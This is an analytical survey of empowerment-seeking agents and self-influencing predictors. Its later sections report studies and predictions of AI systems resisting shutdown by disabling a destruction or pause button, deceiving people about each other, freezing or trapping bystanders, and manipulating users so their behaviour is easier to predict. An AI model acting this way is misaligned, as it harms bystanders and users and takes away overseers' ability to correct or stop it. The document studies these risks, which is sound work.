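An agent gains only a little empowerment from noise it can switch on, although such noise trapped the curious agents that had a remote control. A television with a working power switch gives 1 bit, the same as a lamp with a switch. If the workshop had a fifth button that rolled a die, the agent's empowerment would rise to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, just as it would if the button always produced the same new picture. The six faces count as one outcome because the agent can't choose among them.

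### Noise that does

An agent's empowerment falls when noise makes the results of its actions less predictable. Other agents can be a source of this noise. According to *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, if an agent can't accurately predict what another agent will do, interacting with it lowers the first agent's empowerment. In the simulations, agents that maximized empowerment therefore kept out of each other's way and avoided collisions, although no reward depended on collisions.

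Reliability can still lose to variety. Imagine a second workshop with eight buttons, each of which produces the wrong picture one time in ten, with all seven wrong pictures equally likely. Empowerment there is

3 − 0.47 − 0.1 × log₂ 7 = 2.25 bits,

which beats the 2 bits of the perfectly reliable workshop. If the buttons failed one time in five, the figure would be 1.72 bits and the agent would prefer the smaller workshop.

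Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, computed empowerment for every angle and speed of a simulated pendulum. It was highest when the pendulum stood upright and still, a position that takes constant small corrections to hold. An agent that maximizes empowerment would therefore balance the pendulum upright rather than let it hang, even though a hanging pendulum is easier to predict and stays in place without corrections.

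### The horizon

Which places score well can depend on how many steps ahead empowerment is calculated. With one step, an agent in a tiny room can score as well as one in an open field, because the room's walls are more than a step away. Salge and colleagues describe a maze of 100 squares where the agent can stay put or move in four directions, and observes only its position. With five steps, the squares score between 3.46 bits, for 11 reachable squares, and 5.52 bits, for 46. With 100 steps, the agent can get from any square to any other, so every square scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and empowerment gives the agent no reason to prefer one to another.

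Some forms of control exist only over multiple steps. In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, Tsiokos (2026) compared two versions of a ring-shaped world. In one, the effect of moving left or right depended on a phase that changed from step to step, so the order of the moves mattered. One-step empowerment was 1.05 bits in both versions. Two-step empowerment was 1.66 bits in the version where order mattered and 1.12 bits in the other.

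In robotics, too long a horizon can also reduce estimated empowerment to zero. Daubt and Redder (2026) estimate a drone's empowerment in *C-STEP* from the space it can reach without crashing, and over a long enough horizon every sampled path may hit something. They set the horizon to the time the drone needs to stop from full speed. When they multiplied the ordinary navigation reward by this estimate, the share of successful flights over 100 random layouts rose from 82 to 99 percent, but the average time to get past the obstacle also rose, from 6.6 to 7.6 seconds.

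### The sensor

The choice of sensor matters even more. One of the oldest demonstrations, which Salge and colleagues also describe, puts a box in the middle of an empty grid. If the agent can push the box but can't perceive it, every square has the same empowerment, whereas if it can also perceive the box, empowerment is higher near it. The agent can cause the same changes in both cases, but it can tell them apart only in the second. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes empowerment as the options that are both available and visible to an organism.

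The same thing happens on a larger scale. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, trained a simulated ant in an arena with a ball. When empowerment covered all 42 measurements of the ant's body and the ball, the ant walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there. When it covered only the ball's position, the ant went to the ball.

Designers therefore decide much of what an empowerment-seeking agent will seek, although the formula contains no goal, and they can decide badly. For example, a slider that moves by one millimetre, with a sensor that reads it to the nearest thousandth, has 1,000 distinguishable positions and gives almost 10 bits, five times as much as the workshop. With no noise and perfect precision, empowerment in a continuous world is infinite, which is why Daubt and Redder redefined it and why *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior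 in Groups* (2026) adds noise to the sensor. Ji and colleagues proved that in worlds with a finite number of states, high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to new tasks, provided that the tasks favour no particular direction. But they found that in continuous worlds, a state can have unlimited empowerment and be almost useless for adapting to a new task.

Even in the dark room, an agent's empowerment depends on its sensors. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The two actions are the same if only the page counts, but different if the reader also feels their hands. Similarly, an agent with four fingers that it can feel has 2 bits of empowerment in the dark room, because it can wiggle any finger and feel which one moved. It still has only 2 bits in the workshop, because it learns nothing from each picture that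 it didn't already learn from feeling its finger move. This agent would have no reason to leave the dark room. To prevent this, the designer has to leave the fingers out of the calculation, which requires knowing beforehand which effects are worth having.

### Misjudging one's own empowerment

The calculations so far have used the true effects of each action. An agent has to estimate those effects with its world model, and the estimate can be wrong in either direction.

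An agent that has just entered the workshop with a blank model expects each picture with probability 1/4, whichever button it presses. By its own estimate, knowing the button doesn't help it predict the picture, so its empowerment is 2 − 2 = 0 bits. The most rewarding of the four rooms therefore scores no higher than the dice room, and the reward gives the agent no incentive to press a button and find out what it does. Salge and colleagues say that empowerment isn't designed for exploration. It identifies good places once the agent knows how its surroundings respond, but it may give an agent that knows little else about the world no reason to learn more.

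Overconfidence has the opposite effect. If an agent believes that the two-button machine swaps its colours one time in ten when it really does so half the time, it will estimate its empowerment at 0.53 bits when the true value is zero. Jung and colleagues describe a common way this happens. Their program predicts several steps ahead by feeding its best guess for each step into the prediction for the next. This leaves out the uncertainty in each guess, so the program underestimates the spread of outcomes. They considered the error negligible over the three to five steps they used, but it would grow over longer horizons.

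A third mistake is to confuse correlation with control. Suppose an agent in the pattern room knows the string and presses one button before every 1 and another before every 0. In a record of its behaviour, the mutual information between button and digit is about 1 bit, even though the buttons do nothing. To avoid this mistake, the agent has to vary its actions independently of everything else and check whether the digits change with them. Tsiokos built a test for the same error, in which a fixed schedule determined what happened next. A model that treated the schedule as the agent's own action gave an empowerment of 1 bit, while the correct model gave 0.

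Ji and colleagues avoid part of the problem by estimating empowerment from skills the agent learns. One policy learns many different skills, and a second network guesses which skill the agent was using from where it started and ended up. The better the guesses, the higher the estimate. In the workshop, with one skill for each button, a network that always identifies the skill with certainty gives log₂ (1 ÷ ¼), or 2 bits. One that gives the right skill a probability of one half gives 1 bit. In theory this method can underestimate empowerment but not overestimate it. A separate policy then learns to go wherever the estimate is highest.

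In practice, the network could sometimes identify skills from tiny movements of the ant's body, so skills that achieved little could score highly. An older method, run for comparison, sometimes led the ant to kick the ball into a corner, where the ant has fewer ways to move it and empowerment should be low.

### Lava, walls and ice

*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compared empowerment with two kinds of curiosity in a grid world with lava that killed the agent, walls that blocked it and ice on which it slipped in random directions. The agent began in a corner and had to get past a bottleneck of walls and lava to reach the rest of the map. From there, it could reach a larger area by a shortcut across the ice or by a longer, safer route. The two curiosity rewards were for novelty, meaning rarely visited states, and for information gain. A third reward was for one-step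 empowerment, and the study also tested adding or multiplying information gain and empowerment.

The first agent kept a simple table of what had followed each action in each position. It ran five times with each reward, for 10,000 steps each time. With information gain, it explored the most but often died, because it kept trying to learn how the ice behaved and slid into the lava. With empowerment, it stayed in its starting state and never died. With the sum of the two rewards, it discovered the most new states per death, because it explored most of the map but avoided the ice once it recognized the ice as uncontrollable.

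The setup probably explains the empowerment agent's failure better than a preference for safety does. The agent could step forward, turn left or turn right, and its state included the direction it faced. On any ordinary square, these actions have three different results, even when the agent faces a wall. Every ordinary square therefore has an empowerment of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and the agent gains nothing by moving between them. For squares where the agent had not yet tried its actions, its estimate of empowerment was zero, because the table started with equal probabilities for every outcome.

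The second agent, based on a program called Dreamer, learned its own world model from images over a million steps. With empowerment as its reward, it explored all of its starting room but still didn't get through the bottleneck. Mantiuk and colleagues then trained it in four simpler kinds of world, which were either harmful or harmless and either deterministic or random. Afterward they tested it on new layouts with an ordinary task reward. Novelty and information gain prepared it better for the deterministic worlds, and empowerment for the random ones. The combined rewards generally did at least as well as either of their parts.

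During training in deterministic worlds, the empowerment agent settled into what the experimenters call a "comfort zone", near its starting point or as far as possible from walls and lava. With the same reward, it kept roaming in random worlds, where obstacles moved about and staying still would have reduced its control.

The information-gain agent spent its time watching walls that moved at random, but this is weaker evidence against information gain than it seems. The Dreamer agent's reward measured how much each new image changed its beliefs about the current situation. A random event changes those beliefs every time, no matter how well the agent knows the odds. The reward was therefore closer to surprise than to the information gain that declined to zero in Gruaz and colleagues' environments.

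The comparison also used a different form of empowerment for each agent. Finding the best action probabilities was too slow for Dreamer, so its reward was calculated as if the agent acted at random.

### When repair costs too much

An agent can also lose control through damage to itself. In Tsiokos's ring world, a part of the agent could break at each step, and a repair action fixed it but used up some of a budget that was refilled periodically. The experiment combined eight probabilities of damage, from 0 to 0.7, with eight amounts of budget used per repair, from 0 to 7. For each of the 64 combinations, the program listed the viable states, those from which the agent could guarantee that it would stay in repair and within budget. It then took the median two-step empowerment over those states.

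At best, 56 states were viable, and median empowerment reached 2.32 bits, equivalent to five positions the agent could reliably reach. Both figures dropped to zero along the same boundary as damage became more likely and repair more demanding.

Part of that collapse follows from a definition, because the program set empowerment to zero wherever no viable state remained, without measuring it. The guarantee is also extremely strict. It depends only on whether damage is possible, so a 10 percent chance of damage counts the same as a 70 percent chance. The boundary mostly marks where the agent can no longer be sure of having the resources for repairs, and it is a poor guide to how fast ordinary control declines as noise grows.

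Another experiment in the same paper measures that more directly. All actions were free, and the conditions differed only in a skill level that determined how often a move to the left or right went wrong. Median empowerment over two steps was 0.73 bits at the lowest of three skill levels, 1.00 at the middle level and 1.34 at the highest. The agent had the same moves at every level, and its empowerment rose by more than 80% because they worked more often.

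## What empowerment-seeking agents do to their surroundings

An agent can raise its empowerment by moving to a place where its actions have more distinct effects, or by rebuilding its current surroundings. Earlier experiments had mostly studied movement. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) gave agents a Minecraft-inspired world of blocks that they could rearrange.

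### Staircases and shafts

On each turn, the agent chose one of twelve actions. It could step in any of four directions, pick up or put down a block of earth on any of its six sides, destroy the block it was carrying, or do nothing. It could carry only one block at a time.

To choose an action, the program simulated each of the twelve available. From each resulting state, it ran 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions and counted the different positions where the agent ended up. The agent then took the action with the highest count. The world was deterministic, so the agent's empowerment over its position was the logarithm of the number of positions it could reach.

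There are about 15 quadrillion sequences of 15 actions, so a sample of 1,000 misses positions that are hard to reach. If one random sequence in 1,000 leads to a position, the sample has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding it. If only one in 10,000 does, the chance is just under 10 percent. The agent therefore favoured positions it could reach in many ways. Salge and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the agent can still reach such positions when something blocks one route.

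The first world measured 3 by 3 blocks and had eight levels, with solid earth filling the lowest five. The same program controlled three kinds of body for 1,000 turns each. A climbing body could step up onto a single block, a non-climbing body could not, and a flying body could also move straight up and down.

The climber dug into the ground and used the earth to build a staircase to the upper levels. In a typical run, its empowerment rose until about turn 700, after which the climber stayed at the top of the stairs. The flyer cleared a shaft down the middle of the world, destroying the blocks, which were only obstacles to it. The non-climber usually stayed where it was, because it could not climb out of a hole. Its empowerment still included the positions it could reach by digging down, so part of it came from options the agent could use only once. Salge and colleagues mention a variant,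 sustainable empowerment, that counts only states from which the agent can return.

They also calculated how much empowerment each world would give a different body in the same position. The finished staircase gave the flyer and the non-climber less empowerment than it gave the climber, and the flyer's shaft suited neither the climber nor the non-climber. But a second climber could have used the first one's staircase immediately, whereas an agent that only walks to a good spot leaves no such structure behind.

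### A bridge, an island, a cave and a dam

The other two experiments added lava. An agent next to a lava block died, and its moves then had no effect. A dead agent can reach only one position, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0, and the program needed no separate penalty for dying.

In one world, a stream of lava cut the agent off from most of the ground. The agent usually took a block from a little way back, placed it over the middle of the stream and crossed. The program only compared states one action away, so it wasn't planning to reach the other side. Picking up the block raised the score because more of the agent's possible futures then included a crossing, and placing the block raised it again.

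In the other world, lava started above ground in the corner opposite the agent and spread every five turns. No agent died in about 50 runs. Most often, the agent placed a block at lava level and stood on this island, sometimes adding bridges to other blocks. The next most common solution was to dig a hole, close it from below and tunnel underground without breaking the ceiling, which gave the agent more room than an island. Some agents stopped the lava with a dam and a trench, usually by adding to blocks they had happened to place earlier. Every run began the same way, so the solutions differed only because of the random sampling.

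The experiments show what a reward for empowerment favours when a program can calculate it well, but not that an agent can learn to favour the same things. Salge and colleagues gave the program an exact model of the world, including the spread of the lava. The agent learned nothing, and the program recomputed the objective for every action. If someone had replaced the count of positions with a different score on turn 500, the agent would have pursued that score from turn 501.

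The experiments also don't show whether an agent would build things to shut out noise, because they contained no noise. The counting method would have to change before anyone could test this, because it treats every outcome in the sample as something the agent can bring about. It would count the six possible results of a die roll as six options.

### Other agents as noise

An agent that loses empowerment because it can't predict another agent can keep its distance or make the other agent more predictable. Suppose the two-button machine with the red and green screen also has a switch that swaps the colours and turns a lamp on or off. Agent A presses the buttons and observes the screen, while agent B works the switch and observes the lamp.

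| Situation | A's empowerment | B's empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| B sets the switch at random, unseen by A | 0 | 1 bit |
| B swaps the colours one time in ten, unseen by A | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |
| B never swaps the colours | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A sees the switch before pressing a button | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A jams the switch | 1 bit | 0 |

B's free choice is as unpredictable to A as a coin toss. A can gain a full bit by looking at the switch, by persuading B to leave it alone, or by jamming it. A reward for A's own empowerment is the same for all three, although jamming takes away B's only choice. A gains more by taking that choice away when B is harder to predict. If B might still move the switch after A has looked, and does so one time in ten, looking gains A only 0.53 bits and jamming becomes the better option.

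Persuasion leaves B's empowerment at 1 bit, because empowerment measures what B could do. If A manipulated B into never touching the switch again, neither agent's empowerment would fall.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* applies this idea to continuous movement. Each agent's possible actions count as signal in its own channel and as noise in the other agents' channels. The program adjusts the agents' action probabilities until no agent can raise its empowerment by changing its own probabilities.

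In one simulation, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums, and each agent turned its own pendulum at the hinge. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon restricted the weaker one. When their strengths were similar, both could stand upright, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent. The experimenters then made one agent maximize the other's empowerment, which helped the other stand upright in many cases where it was too weak to do so alone.

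Even a single pendulum has the most empowerment when upright, so the stronger pendulum may have restricted the weaker one as a side effect of standing up rather than to make it more predictable.

A larger simulation shows that agents maximizing empowerment need not make their surroundings as orderly as possible. In it, 125 agents moved at constant speed in a flock, each tending to turn the way its neighbours were heading. With that tendency alone, the flock lined up in one direction, and the average agent's empowerment fell steadily as it lost control over its own heading. When each agent also steered to maximize its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In another run, 99 agents steered to maximize the empowerment of one leader. They lined up with each other, and the leader moved against them.

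### Human empowerment as a goal for AI

Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI safety, argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that an AI should maximize people's empowerment instead of its own. People want different things, but almost everyone would like more health, wealth and power, at least as options, so plans for very different long-term goals have a lot in common. An AI that gave people more options would help with most of their goals without knowing what they were. Cannell also traces curiosity, the pursuit of status and fun to empowerment, but treats sexual attraction as the main exception.

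The "almost" in Cannell's title allows for short-term pleasures. Spending $100 on a good meal leaves a person with fewer options than saving the money, so an AI that cared only about long-term empowerment would always recommend saving. Cannell would model short-term pleasures separately, which he expects to be much easier than modelling everything people want in the long run. But the AI would then have to know how much future power a good meal is worth to someone, the kind of knowledge the proxy was supposed to make unnecessary.

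*My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* sets out where Steven Byrnes, another writer on AI safety, agrees and disagrees with Cannell. One difficulty for Cannell's argument is that people may pursue something useful because they have an inborn drive for it, because they have learned from experience that it helps, or because they have worked out that it will. Empowerment fully explains the desire only in the last two cases. Someone with an inborn desire for status may want it even when it brings no other advantage, and an AI that provided only options would not account for that desire.

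An AI might also empower people by changing them, for example by making them hungrier for power so that they accumulate more wealth. One reply is that an AI more capable than people could provide the wealth more efficiently itself. This is plausible for wealth, but it doesn't address manipulation that leaves a person's options intact. For example, if A persuades B never to touch the switch, B can still touch it. People can also use their new options to make bigger mistakes, and they might not want an AI to remove every challenge from their lives.

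Cannell's argument works best for one person in isolation. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to a bystander. They placed a user, a bystander and an AI assistant on a grid of 25 squares with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal, which reappeared elsewhere when they reached it. One kind of assistant learned to maximize the user's empowerment over the next three steps, and another inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. They counted an assistant as disempowering the bystander if the bystander had less influence over later states than with an assistant that acted at random.

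The table gives the share of layouts in which this happened, out of 100 random layouts for each set of abilities.

| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

By this definition, any loss of influence counts, however small. An assistant that was as likely to help the bystander as to harm it would score 50 percent, so the figures other than the 96 percent are less alarming than they look.

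Individual runs show how the assistants harmed the bystander. An assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. Another built a narrow passage and stood in it. When a box trapped the bystander in a corner, an assistant that could move any box left the box there, because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as noise. They think the empowerment-maximizing assistant had less reason to do so because its calculation already assumed that the bystander moved at random.

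This explanation seems incomplete. Agent A knew that B set the switch at random, and A still gained by jamming it. A better explanation may be that the user's empowerment covered the whole state of the grid, including the bystander's position. Noise that an agent observes separately does not lower its empowerment, so the bystander's wandering would lower the user's empowerment only when the bystander got in the user's way.

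Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. Someone also has to decide how much weight each person gets, and with many bystanders, the assistant may not know what actions they could all take.

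### Counting the goals people can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replace empowerment with a measure of how many goals a person can reach. For each possible goal, the AI estimates the probability P that the person would achieve it if they wanted to. The person's power, with the setting that the paper recommends, is

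power = log₂ ( sum of P² over all possible goals ).

Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to outcomes a person can reliably bring about. A choice between two certain outcomes gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, each reachable with probability ½, gives log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

Three of the four rooms show how strong this preference is. We assume that each goal is to see a particular picture at the next step and that the person knows how the buttons work.

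| Room | Sum of P² | Power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 4 × 1² = 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Dark room | 1² = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dice room | 6 × (1/6)² = 1/6 | −2.585 bits | 0 |

Empowerment is the same in the dark room and the dice room, but Heitzig and Potham's measure is 2.585 bits higher in the dark room, which is the full entropy of the die. An AI that maximized this measure would have a reason to remove randomness from people's lives even when this gave them no more control, and even if they enjoyed playing dice.

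When there is more than one person, the AI adds up 2^−power for everyone and tries to keep the sum small. Suppose two people have 1 bit of power each, so the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the AI takes away one person's only choice, that person's term rises to 1, and no increase in the other person's power can bring the sum below 1.

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small grid world where a locked door blocked a person from their goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, although it didn't know which square the person wanted to reach. Few side effects were possible because the world had only one person and one door.

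In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) analyse simple mathematical models and make informal predictions. Several of the predicted behaviours are welcome. A robot that maximized empowerment would offer a person as many options as possible, whereas a robot with the paper's objective would offer fewer, because people make more mistakes when they have too many. It would also ask for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong command one time in ten, and each step of delay reduces the value of reaching the goal by 1 percent, obeying immediately gives the person a score of 0.89 for each goal, and asking once raises it to 0.96. Asking twice lowers it slightly, because of the extra delay and the chance of another mistake.

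The robot would usually let people pause it, but it would disable a button that destroyed it. Its objective counts human power, including the power people get from its help, so destroying it would permanently reduce that power. For the same reason, it might disable the pause button if people relied heavily on the robot or were likely to press the button often.

Heitzig and Potham also expect that the robot might deceive people about each other. If everyone could better reach their goals by cooperating, but each person correctly expects the others not to, the robot could increase human power by making them all expect cooperation. The robot might also gain more power than the people it serves, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether such effects are undesirable, since the effects occur only when total human power rises by the robot's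 measure. That rise is weak reassurance, because they think the measure probably misses important aspects of power and therefore recommend against maximizing it fully.

### Would a universal agent seek empowerment anyway?

All these agents seek empowerment because a designer made it their objective. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that a sufficiently general agent would maximize it even if no designer had done so.

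Hayashi and Takahashi start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reward-maximizing agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, weighs each by the evidence, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could do this. A later version, Self-AIXI, learns to predict its own actions instead of searching every possible plan. Under suitable assumptions, it eventually performs as well as AIXI. Hayashi and Takahashi give Self-AIXI an objective that penalizes the divergence between its predicted policy and the optimal one.

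The derivation begins with the mutual information between an action a and its outcome s, written as

I = average of log₂ [ p(a | s) / p(a) ].

Here p(a) is the probability of the action beforehand, and p(a | s) is its probability for someone who has seen the outcome. The second is usually hard to calculate, so researchers replace it with a learned guess, q(a | s). The result is variational empowerment:

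V = average of log₂ [ q(a | s) / p(a) ].

Subtracting one from the other gives

V = I − D,

where D is the average divergence of the guess from the correct probabilities. D is never negative, so V can't exceed I. This is why the skill-guessing method that Ji and colleagues used for the ant can underestimate empowerment but not overestimate it.

Hayashi and Takahashi then substitute the optimal policy for p(a | s) and Self-AIXI's predicted policy for q(a | s), so D becomes the divergence between the two policies. As Self-AIXI learns, D falls to zero, and they conclude that variational empowerment reaches its maximum. They therefore argue that a universal agent seeks power intrinsically, even when power doesn't immediately increase its reward.

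The conclusion doesn't follow, because reducing D only tightens the bound. When an agent presses both buttons equally often on the two-button machine that swaps its colours one time in ten, the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If the agent assigns each button a probability of one half whatever the colour, V is 0 and D is 0.53. Once it learns that the colour identifies the button nine times in ten, V is 0.53 and D is 0. Learning has raised V to its maximum without making the buttons work any better.

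To increase I, the agent would have to change what its actions can do, for instance by moving from the dark room to the workshop. Reducing D gives it no reason to move. I is zero in the dark room, so an agent there has also reached the maximum when D is zero.

If an agent gets 1 point for each step in the dark room and nothing elsewhere, the optimal policy is to go there and stay. Self-AIXI would learn to predict and follow this policy, so D would fall to zero even though the agent had no empowerment in the room.

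The substitution of policies is also a problem because a policy gives the probability of an action before the outcome, while p(a | s) is the probability of the action inferred from the outcome. For a single action, the substitution makes the optimal policy both the numerator and the denominator in the formula for I. The ratio is then always 1 and its logarithm 0, so the workshop scores no better than the dark room.

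Hayashi and Takahashi also say that maximizing reward often requires an agent to seek states where it has more control. That may well be true, but it makes power a means to reward. They describe an agent choosing between two regions that offer the same short-term reward but different amounts of control. An agent with an added bonus for empowerment would choose the region with more control, while AIXI would do so only if the extra control led to more reward later.

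## Predictors that make the world easier to predict

A news site that puts the stories it expects visitors to click at the top of the page affects those clicks, whereas a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. If the developers reward the site's prediction software only for accuracy, it can improve by learning what visitors click or by making their clicks easier to predict, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. Berseth and colleagues rewarded SMiRL for orderly surroundings, but nobody has rewarded this software for them, and its developers may not think of it as an agent.

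*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a learner's input data caused by the learner's own outputs. If a crash predictor is trained in summer and then used on snowy roads, the shift in its data is an ordinary one. If its warnings make drivers brake and so prevent the crashes it predicted, the shift is auto-induced, and in this case welcome. Auto-induced shift becomes a problem when the system scores better by changing its task instead of doing it.

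### Incentives that training can hide

Krueger and colleagues distinguish three things that people often confuse. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is revealed to the learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than by chance. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way more often than by chance.

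Suppose some visitors to the news site are much harder to predict than others. Driving them away would raise accuracy, so there is an incentive to do it. But if training grades each prediction separately, the incentive stays hidden, because nothing connects today's more predictable audience with the stories that put the others off last month. Even if the incentive is revealed, the system may not pursue it, for instance because working out which stories drive people away is too hard.

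We can therefore tell from the reward function whether an incentive is present, but not whether it is revealed, because that also depends on the training method. Krueger and colleagues showed this with two deliberately simple tests.

### Paying for an easier question

In their supervised test, a learner predicts two random numbers, A and B, at every step. Both come from bell curves centred on zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. A's variance is always 1. B's variance is σ², unless the learner's last prediction for A was above 0.5, in which case B is exactly 0.

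The loss is the squared error. If the learner predicts p for A, its expected error on A is 1 + p², so a prediction just above 0.5 costs an extra 0.25. On the next step it saves σ². Over a long run, the trade pays whenever σ² is greater than 0.25. With σ² equal to 1, the expected errors per step after the first are:

| Prediction for A | Error on A | Error on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
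| Just above 0.5 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |

Ordinary gradient descent does not account for this trade-off. It computes how the present error would change if the present prediction moved slightly. The slope of 1 + p² is 2p, so each update pushes a positive p back towards zero. The reduction in error on B comes one step later, when training treats it as a fact about the data, and no gradient links it to the earlier prediction. Learners with ordinary training passed the test.

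Population-based training adds selection by training many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, overwriting the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. In this test, it ranked learners by their loss on the last step of each interval. A learner that happens to predict 0.6 for A will usually reach that step with B already fixed at 0. Its expected loss is then 1.36 instead of 2, so selection tends to copy it, along with its high prediction for A.

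Selection compares whole learners by their results, which include any effects a learner has had on its own data. Population-based training often failed the test for this reason, even though the loss function was unchanged. It failed more often with short intervals, which allow more rounds of selection, and with large populations, which are more likely to contain a learner that starts with a high prediction.

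### Cooperating with one's past self

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by ½ and lowers the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0, and one that always defects averages −½. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so that only the immediate reward counted. They wanted the agents to defect, since an agent that doesn't value later rewards should have no incentive to shape its later observations.

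The agents defected without selection, as expected, but often cooperated under population-based training. They did so even when selection happened after every step, which a longer time horizon can't explain. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favours cooperation through a correlation, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too. In a population of steady cooperators and steady defectors, the cooperators earn 0 at each step and the defectors earn −½, so ranking agents by one step's reward is enough to favour cooperation.

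Q-learning showed that this can happen without any selection. In the simplest version, with a discount factor of 0, the agent keeps an average of the reward it has received after each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. In three of five runs, the agent went on cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. A single defection after a spell of cooperation earns ½, which raises the average for defecting. Once the agent starts defecting regularly, each defection earns −½ and the average falls again. The two averages can therefore stay close together, and the agent keeps returning to cooperation.

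The Q-learning result is fragile. In a larger set of 30 runs, 10 agents mostly cooperated, but only because the experimenters had started them in a state of cooperation and given them an invented memory of a bad defection. Without that help, the agents always learned to defect. Where cooperation took hold, it lasted in runs of 50,000 steps. These agents behaved as if they were investing in their future, although their learning rule contained no estimate of it.

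Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy, context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner accepts a loss to make its environment easier, the next learner to arrive there gets the benefit. Swapping reduced undesired behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests. The main exception was a population of ten agents with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

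### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, a small neural network picks the top article, and the user clicks on something. Showing an article makes that type of user more interested in similar articles. Users also become more likely to return if the top article suits them. The researchers trained the network only to predict clicks.

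The experimenters built the shift into this world, so it also happened under ordinary training. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually had only one type of user. The experimenters tested whether selection would make the shift larger. Over 20 trials, population-based training raised accuracy sooner, changed the audience and its interests faster, and changed interests more overall than ordinary training did.

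Greater accuracy might go with greater change in users, so the experimenters also compared learners at the same level of accuracy. Selection was associated with less change in users than ordinary training below 60 percent accuracy, and with more change above it. This suggests that the strong learners owed more of their accuracy to having changed their users. A system could therefore look harmless in early tests and start to exploit its influence as it improved.

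Context swapping failed here. It made no clear difference to the shift when used with selection, and it mainly slowed learning when used without selection. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment because the copies of the site drift apart, and what works on one audience no longer works on another. Real audiences would presumably drift apart too.

### Must a predictor know about itself?

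In Abram Demski's short story The Parable of Predict-O-Matic (2019), developers build a machine purely to make accurate predictions, and it ends up interfering with the world. For example, its forecast that stocks will rise makes them rise. Much of the discussion that followed was about whether a machine would need some concept of itself to interfere in this way.

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that a predictor would need an extra step to account for the effects of its own forecast, and that ordinary machine learning doesn't supply one. A stock analyst about to call a company overvalued may realize that the article will sink the share price, and then look for a forecast that will still be accurate after it is published. The machine can't use its forecast as an input, because it hasn't made the forecast yet. If it tries to simulate itself, the simulation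 must contain another simulation, and so on without end.

A commenter, evhub, replied that training favours simple models. A machine that had to represent its own behaviour would store the same information twice, as the machinery that makes predictions and as a description of that machinery. Using the same machinery to make predictions and to represent itself would be simpler, and the machine would then in effect recognize itself. John_Maxwell answered that this is like expecting a file-compression program to be especially good at compressing its own source code.

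Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, drew a more useful distinction based on where the training data come from. If the outcomes are already on record, no prediction can affect them, so training gives no advantage to a machine that anticipates its own influence. If developers grade the machine's forecasts against what happens after it issues them, self-fulfilling forecasts score well. John_Maxwell thought the second method sounded more like reinforcement learning. Finnveden pointed out that developers could train a machine this way and still believe they were doing ordinary supervised learning.

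A machine can come to make self-fulfilling forecasts without any self-knowledge. Demski described a person who often asks the machine what they will do next and tends to follow the answer. The machine's forecasts make the person's behaviour slightly more regular, the machine learns the regularities, and its next forecasts reinforce them, though neither the person nor the machine is aiming for a self-fulfilling forecast.

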